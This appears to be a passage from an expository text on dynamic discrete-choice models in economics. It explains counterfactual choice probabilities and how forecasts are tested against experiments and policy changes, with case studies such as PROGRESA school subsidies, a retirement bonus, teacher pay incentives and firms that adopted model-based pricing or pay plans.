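The researchers also looked for the fewest changes that would have guaranteed a given expected result under every causal model within the bounds. In one episode that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most cases, but reaching the goal in most cases required two changes. The Gumbel-max model often gave fewer changes than these guarantees required. The three changes in the therapy study might likewise not have been enough to produce the predicted improvement.

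### What the decision maker would have chosen

The same problem arises when the question is about the decision maker's own choice. In the two-state bus example, the owner replaces an old engine 41 per cent of the time when a replacement costs 2, and 22 per cent of the time when it costs 3. Suppose the owner replaced an old engine one day when the cost was 2. Would they have replaced it if the cost had been 3?

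If the taste shock is a fixed fact about that day, the three steps apply. The decision to replace shows that this was one of the 41 days in every 100 on which the shocks favour replacing strongly enough at the lower price. The higher price requires stronger shocks, so the 22 days on which the owner would replace at that price are all among those 41. The chance is therefore

$$\frac{0.225}{0.409}=0.55$$

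If the choice is freshly random, as in the entropy account, the owner's actual decision is no evidence of what they would have done at another price, so the chance is 22 per cent.

| | Owner actually replaced | Owner actually kept | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste shock fixed that day | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| Choice freshly random | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Both readings give the same choice probabilities at every price, so they fit any data on choices equally well. A supplier can forecast sales with either reading, but someone asking about this particular engine has to pick one.

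Intermediate answers are possible too. *Transition choice probabilities in logit* (Delle Site and Salucci, 2015) derives formulas for two choices whose shocks are independent, identical or partly related. The answer for the bus owner rises from 22 per cent when the shocks are independent to 55 per cent when they are identical. With no assumption about the shocks, the bounds formula gives 0 to 55 per cent. An answer below 22 per cent would mean that the owner's reasons for replacing the engine at the lower price tended to count against replacing it at the higher one, which is hard to imagine.

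A question about a past case compares two versions of the same day, so the shocks can be the same in both. Delle Site and Salucci call identical shocks a restrictive assumption because a person's tastes may change between choices, which is a good objection when the choices happen at different times. In *Consumers' welfare and compensating variation*, Delle Site, de Palma and Kilani (2021) make this distinction for transport policies, where analysts compare the same period with and without a change and usually keep the shocks fixed.

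Their example, a model of travel choices fitted to French census data, shows why. In the model, a congestion charge on an imaginary route into a city cuts the share of commuters who drive from 63.3 to 51.3 per cent. With fixed shocks, 12 per cent of commuters give up driving and nobody else changes how they travel. With independent shocks, about 31 per cent give up driving and another 19 per cent start driving, even though the charge makes driving less attractive overall.

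The choice between the two readings also affects the estimate of who gains or loses. The average commuter loses 1.50 euros per trip, before counting any benefit from the money raised. This average is the same however the shocks are related, as long as income does not affect the choice. With fixed shocks, people who keep driving lose 2.62 euros, those who switch lose 1.32 on average, and everyone else loses nothing. Von Haefen's *Incorporating Observed Choice into the Construction of Welfare Measures* also uses a person's actual choice to estimate how a change would affect their welfare.

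Fixed shocks are therefore more natural to assume if the hidden reasons are facts such as a broken part or a full service bay, as Rust supposed for Zurcher. They are harder to defend if the owner was almost indifferent and might have decided differently an hour later. Records from that day can help refine the estimate. If a repair diary shows that the engine had seized that morning, the owner would almost certainly have replaced it at either price, so the chance would be well above 55 per cent. If the diary shows that the engine was running well and a service bay was free, the chance would probably be lower.

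## Checking forecasts against changes that really happened

If engine prices change, an analyst can compare a forecast of how often owners will replace their engines with how often they actually do. The analyst still cannot observe what would have happened to the same engine on the same day at another price.

Analysts often use an easier test: they fit the model to part of the data and check how well it predicts the rest. This can show that a model has fitted chance patterns, but it reveals little about what-if answers, because both parts of the data come from the same conditions. For example, the four bus models with different costs all predict that the owner replaces 41 per cent of old engines at the current price, so they would score exactly the same on any further records from that period.

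Now suppose that the cost of a replacement really rises by 50 per cent, and the analyst observes 200 periods that start with an old engine. The four models predict about 45, 60, 76 and 82 replacements. Chance would typically shift these totals by only six or seven, so the analyst could usually tell the first model from the others using the new records.

However, other things may change at the same time as the price. If fuel became more expensive in the same month, a forecast might be wrong because of the fuel price rather than the model. A randomised experiment largely avoids this problem.

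### Forecasting the results of an experiment

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who is offered a programme, so the people who get the offer and those who do not should have similar preferences and circumstances. In a holdout design, the analyst fits the model only to the group without the offer, adds the programme to that group's decision problem and re-solves it. The analyst then compares the forecast with the behaviour of the group that got the offer, whose data were held back. Todd and Wolpin point out that a bad forecast then indicates a fault in the model, since the two groups differ only by chance. They trace the design to David Wise, who in 1985 fitted a model of housing demand to families without a rent subsidy and forecast the behaviour of families who were offered one.

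The design works only if the untreated group faces differences that affect its choices in the same way the programme would. In a village without school subsidies, for instance, some children could earn more than others by working, and a family gives up that wage when it sends a child to school. If a peso of subsidy has the same effect as a peso less in wages, the analyst can work out the response to a subsidy from the response to wages.

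Analysts can estimate some effects, such as the stigma of claiming a benefit, only from people who were offered the benefit. In these cases, they can reverse the design by fitting the model to the treated group and forecasting the untreated one.

### School subsidies in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government launched PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. The programme started in 1998 in 320 villages chosen at random from 506, and the other 186 had to wait. The payments rose with the child's grade, and a family's total benefits came to about a quarter of the average family income.

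In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), an earlier version of their 2006 article, Todd and Wolpin modelled a married couple who decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child will go to school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. They fitted the model to families in the waiting villages, and to families in the programme villages before the payments began. They then added the payments to family income, re-solved the model and forecast school attendance in the programme villages in 1998.

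For children aged 12 to 15, the forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual attendance rates of about 75 per cent for girls and 76 per cent for boys. The match was partly luck. With only about 220 girls and 260 boys in the comparison, chance could easily have moved the actual rates by three points. Errors at different ages also cancelled out. Among boys, for example, the forecast was about two points too low at ages 12 and 13 and more than four points too high at 14 and 15.

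Most of these children would have gone to school without the subsidy, so a better test is whether the model predicted the increase. Experimental estimates of the increase for girls ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 percentage points, depending on the method, and the model predicted 10.1 for girls in the programme villages. The model predicted a similar increase for boys, but the measured increase was smaller and usually not statistically distinguishable from zero.

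The largest errors were for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. The model overestimated their attendance by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys. These children were deciding whether to go on with secondary school, where PROGRESA's payments were highest.

### Why another team fitted its model to the experiment

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, studied the same programme but fitted their model to villages both with and without it. They doubted that a peso of subsidy has the same effect as a peso less in wages, because a family might value extra money differently depending on whether the child is at school or at work. They could not test this using only wages in villages without the programme, where nobody receives a subsidy.

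They estimated that a peso of subsidy adds about four times as much to the value of school as a peso of wages adds to the value of work, and a statistical test clearly rejected equal effects. They then fitted a second version of the model to the waiting villages alone, assuming equal effects as Todd and Wolpin had done. The experiment raised boys' enrolment by an average of 5 percentage points. The model fitted to both groups gave an increase of 4.7 points, and the version fitted to the waiting villages gave 3.1.

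The first figure is closer, but the researchers had fitted that model to the same boys whose enrolment it describes, so the figure is not a forecast. Even with that fitting, the model missed the peak in the programme's effect, which was 14 percentage points at age 14. The second figure is a forecast, and it missed almost two-fifths of the effect.

Attanasio and colleagues suggest that the assumption of equal effects may also explain Todd and Wolpin's poor 2003 forecast for boys. But that forecast was too high, while the same assumption made Attanasio's forecast too low. The two teams also used different benchmarks. Todd and Wolpin studied only families without land, and the measured effect on boys was smaller in these families than in the full sample.

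Attanasio and colleagues estimate that the experiment also raised children's wages in the programme villages by about 6 per cent, because fewer children were available for work. Both models of family decisions take these wages as given. Higher wages make school less attractive, so the forecast from the waiting villages became even lower when the researchers allowed for the increase.

Fitting the model to the whole experiment reveals more about how families respond, but leaves no group to test it on. Todd and Wolpin note that an analyst can first hold one group back to test the model, then refit it to everyone.

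### A bonus for early retirement

A sudden change in an employer's rules can also test a forecast. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, studied a large American company that in 1982 offered many of its older office workers a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they left that year. They fitted several models to departures among 993 men in 1980, then forecast how many of the 800 still there in 1982 would leave.

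The first kind of model, a probit, is a statistical formula that links the chance of leaving to a list of variables without solving a decision problem. The second, the option value model, compares leaving now with leaving at the best single later date. The third, a dynamic programming model, solves the Bellman equation and so allows for workers changing their plans as they learn more. The table gives a measure of the gap between predicted and actual departures at each age. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

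| Model | Error in 1980, the year used for fitting | Error in the 1982 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Probit with age and the calculated gain from staying | 35.5 | 108.2 |
| Probit with pay, pension and Social Security variables | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, Gumbel shocks | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal shocks | 40.7 | 25.0 |

The two probits fitted the 1980 data best but gave the worst forecasts. The first predicted almost no response to the bonus because its chance of leaving rose with age, which the bonus did not change. The second used a horizon of only one year and predicted far too many departures.

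The forward-looking models correctly predicted a large increase, but they made substantial errors at particular ages.

| Age | Left in 1981 | Left in 1982 | Option value forecast for 1982 | Dynamic programming forecast, Gumbel shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 7% | 4% | 16% | 16% |
| 58 | 4% | 18% | 30% | 38% |
| 60 | 11% | 43% | 42% | 52% |
| 62 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 70% |
| 64 | 37% | 71% | 45% | 62% |

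At age 56, the bonus seems to have had no effect, although both models predicted a large one. At age 64, both predicted too few departures. Sylvester Schieber, who commented on the study, added that an employer also needs to know which workers will leave, and totals by age cannot test whether the models predict this. In a follow-up, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement*, found that the option value and dynamic programming models again gave similar results and forecast the effect of a special retirement offer fairly well.

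A modern machine-learning method could fit the 1980 departures more closely than any of these models. But there was no bonus in 1980, so the analyst would have to decide how to represent one, for example as extra pay or as a larger pension. In a decision model, the bonus is money that the worker gets for leaving in 1982, and re-solving the model predicts how workers will respond.

Forward-looking models do not always forecast better than statistical ones. Todd and Wolpin describe a test of Keane and Wolpin's model of young men's careers. The researchers fitted the model to men aged 16 to 26 and used it to forecast their jobs between the ages of 27 and 44. The model predicted white-collar employment better than a statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse. A version in which the men ignored the future gave forecasts of jobs and wages that were not credible.

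### Paying teachers by the day

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) reversed the holdout design in *Incentives Work*, a study of village schools in India run by a charity, Seva Mandir. In a randomly chosen group of schools, cameras recorded the teachers' attendance. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month plus 50 rupees for every day they worked beyond the tenth. Teachers in the other schools earned 1,000 rupees a month however often they came. The teachers with cameras worked an average of 17.2 days a month, compared with 12.9 for the others.

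The pay rule gives a teacher different incentives at different points in the month. A teacher who has worked ten days earns 50 rupees for each extra day, but one who has worked three days with only five left cannot reach the threshold, so coming to work earns them nothing more. The researchers used these differences to estimate how strongly teachers respond to money. They then removed the daily payment from the model, solved it again and compared its forecast with how teachers on fixed pay behaved.

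The simplest version assumed that all teachers had the same preferences and that the taste shocks were new each day. It reproduced the attendance of the teachers it was fitted to almost perfectly, at 17.2 days, but it predicted 1.3 days for the teachers on fixed pay, who actually attended 12.9.

Illness and lasting differences between teachers may explain the error. A teacher who is ill for two weeks falls behind the bonus threshold and may stay away because they are still ill. In a model without lasting shocks, this absence looks like a response to the lost bonus, so the estimated effect of money is too large. When the researchers let shocks persist and included two types of teacher, the forecast for fixed pay was 12.9 days, the same as the actual figure.

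A second test came when Seva Mandir changed the pay rule. Teachers now received 700 rupees for up to 12 days' work and 70 rupees for each further day, so someone who worked 20 days would earn 1,260 rupees instead of 1,000. The researchers' four preferred versions of the model predicted that teachers would work between 17.8 and 20.2 days a month. In the first months under the new rule, they worked 17.4 days a month.

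Duflo and colleagues consider this a good result, and the forecasts were right that attendance would rise. But a forecast of no change from the previous 17.2 days would have been more accurate than any of the four versions. Because the change in pay had so little effect, the test could reveal a large overestimate but could not show that the models forecast small changes well.

### Companies that followed a model's advice

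In the tests so far, researchers forecast what other people would do. Some companies have also used MDPs to choose their own policies and then tried the policies the models recommended.

Cho and Rust (2010), in *The Flat Rental Puzzle*, studied a company that rented out cars at the same price whatever their age and sold them while they were still fairly new. Their model implied that the company should keep its cars about twice as long and rent out the older ones at a discount. Cho and Rust predicted that this would raise long-run profits by at least 6 per cent for some types of car and by more than 140 per cent for others.

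The company tried discounts at four locations for five months, covering more than 4,500 rentals. The average price of renting a car over two years old fell by 13 per cent. Revenue from these cars quadrupled, which more than made up for a 16 per cent fall in revenue from newer ones.

This supports the advice but tests only part of the forecast. The predicted gain in profits depends on keeping cars for years longer, and five months was too short to observe that. Many customers switched to older cars. Cho and Rust had little data on customers and had assumed that the pattern of rentals would barely change, because suitable discounts would leave customers roughly indifferent between old and new cars. The company had abandoned an earlier trial of a 20 per cent discount because too many customers switched to older cars.

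The study also shows a risk of inferring an organisation's rewards from its choices. The company was very profitable, yet Cho and Rust concluded that it was probably replacing its cars too early. An analyst who assumed the company's policy was already the best would have inferred that older cars had large hidden costs. By re-solving that model, the analyst might have predicted the company's future behaviour well, but would have missed the opportunity to increase profits.

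In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, Misra and Nair worked with an American maker of contact lenses. They had three years of records on 87 salespeople, whose pay depended on sales quotas. The company could raise a salesperson's quota after a good period, which is called ratcheting. High sales now could therefore make a later bonus harder to earn, which gave salespeople a reason to hold back. Misra and Nair estimated each salesperson's preferences, then re-solved the model under pay plans without ratcheting.

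The company adopted a new plan based on Misra and Nair's recommendations. Salespeople changed their behaviour in the way the model had predicted, and revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about 12 million dollars a year. Misra and Nair suggest that the true effect may have been larger, because there was a recession at the time. This is hard to check without a similar group of salespeople who stayed on the old plan over the same period. The trial also did not show that the new plan was the best available, because the researchers had compared only a limited set.

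### Whether estimates carry over to another setting

All these forecasts apply estimates from one setting to another. Directly comparing estimates from the two settings is a stricter check, because errors in several estimates can cancel out in a forecast.

The Mexican villages allow such a comparison. The villages that joined PROGRESA first were chosen at random, so wages should have the same effect on schooling there as in the villages that waited. But Attanasio and colleagues estimated a wage coefficient more than three times as large from the waiting villages alone as from all the villages together. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so at least one of the two models must be wrong about how families decide.

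Estimates can also differ when preferences are the same, because rewards can be estimated from choices only relative to the size of the taste shocks. If the shocks are larger in a second setting, an analyst who reused the original estimates would predict choices that are too consistent.

Psychologists have studied this problem with models of how people learn by trial and error which options bring rewards. In *The Interpretation of Computational Model Parameters Depends on the Context*, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) asked 291 people aged 8 to 30 to do three learning tasks in one session, and fitted a model to each task. How randomly a person chose in one task helped to predict how randomly they chose in another, though less well than if the trait had carried over completely. The learning rate, which measures how much a person adjusts after each result, showed no sign of carrying over. In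 some cases it changed with age in opposite directions in different tasks.

These were the same people on the same day, so lasting changes in their character cannot explain the differences. A learning rate estimated in one task seems to describe how a person responds to that task, so it would be a poor basis for predicting how they would behave if the task changed.

### What one successful forecast shows about the next

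The most useful test is a change for which the models that fit the data give different forecasts. The four bus models, for example, give the same forecast for a flat rise in the replacement cost, so a correct forecast of its effect would not help the analyst choose between them.

In the retirement study, both dynamic programming models predicted a large response to the 1982 bonus. Lumsdaine and colleagues then used them to predict what would happen if workers could no longer claim Social Security, the American state pension, before 65. The model with Gumbel shocks predicted that the share of 62-year-olds leaving the company each year would fall from 27 to 18 per cent. The model with normal shocks predicted a fall from 24 to 21 per cent.

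The two models fitted the same departures with very different discount factors, 0.62 and 0.92. A worker with the lower factor cares much more about losing three years of payments now than about income in the distant future, which may be why that model predicts a larger response. The bonus paid workers extra to leave at once, so it did not directly test how they would respond to losing a pension for several years.

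A successful forecast is more useful when the next change resembles the one already tested. Todd and Wolpin used their model to redesign PROGRESA's payments. Their redesign removed the subsidy for grades three to five, because almost all younger children already went to school, and raised it by about 45 per cent for grades six to nine, at roughly the same cost per family. The model predicted that the share of children finishing ninth grade would rise by 3.4 percentage points for girls and 3.8 for boys. Attanasio and colleagues also predicted a large gain from a similar redesign, although their model differs in many ways.

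The experiment had already tested how families respond to subsidies for older children, so this forecast goes only modestly beyond the data. It still depends on how families would respond to payments higher than any they had received. Both teams' forecasts were less accurate for some of the older children whom the new payments would target. The Mexican government later began pilots that removed the primary-school grants and raised those for secondary school, which would test the forecast directly.

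The model that Duflo and colleagues built implies that, for about 1,000 rupees a month, Seva Mandir could get teachers to work 20 days instead of 17 by doubling the number of days before the bonus starts and nearly tripling the daily rate. Duflo and colleagues warn that such simulations may become less reliable further from the pay rules they observed. Under the new rules, a teacher who was ill for a week could lose any chance of a bonus that month, and might react in ways that a model fitted to the old threshold would not predict.

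### Repeated attempts and unpublished failures

Researchers typically try a model, see where it fits badly, change it and try again. Todd and Wolpin note that this makes the usual tests of fit too lenient and the usual margins of error wrong, because neither accounts for the versions researchers rejected.

Holding back data solves this problem only if researchers do not use those data to choose between versions of the model. Suppose a wrong model has a one-in-five chance of matching the held-back group by luck. If researchers try ten such models, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one matches is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent. Reporting only a model that matched would make a lucky result look like a successful forecast.

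In a 2016 study, Frank Schorfheide and Kenneth Wolpin imagined a policymaker who hires two modellers and rewards them for how well their models fit. Modellers who see all the data have an incentive to adjust their models until the fit looks better than it should, but withholding data leaves them less to learn from. In the numerical example that Todd and Wolpin describe, the policymaker did best by holding back half the sample and giving the modellers only the treated group or only the untreated group.

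The teacher study shows how hard it can be to judge a test afterwards. Duflo and colleagues report eight versions of their model, including the ones that failed badly, which is more informative than reporting only the best. But they already knew how often the teachers on fixed pay came to work, so the exact match of 12.9 days is weaker evidence than if they had chosen that version in advance. The change in Seva Mandir's pay rule was a cleaner test, because they had estimated their model and written a first draft before the rule changed. Even so, they added three of the four preferred versions only when a referee suggested them.

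Published studies may also make these models seem to succeed more often than they do. A company that follows a model's advice and loses money has little reason to let the researchers publish the result, and journal editors may find a failed forecast less interesting than a successful one. The car-rental and contact-lens studies show that such advice can work, but not how often, because nobody knows how many other companies tried something similar and stopped.

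Researchers can make a forecast more convincing by publishing it before the change happens, together with the exact version of the model and a margin of error. They can also publish forecasts from simpler methods, including one that predicts no change. For Seva Mandir's new pay rule, the no-change forecast would have been the main one for a model to outperform.
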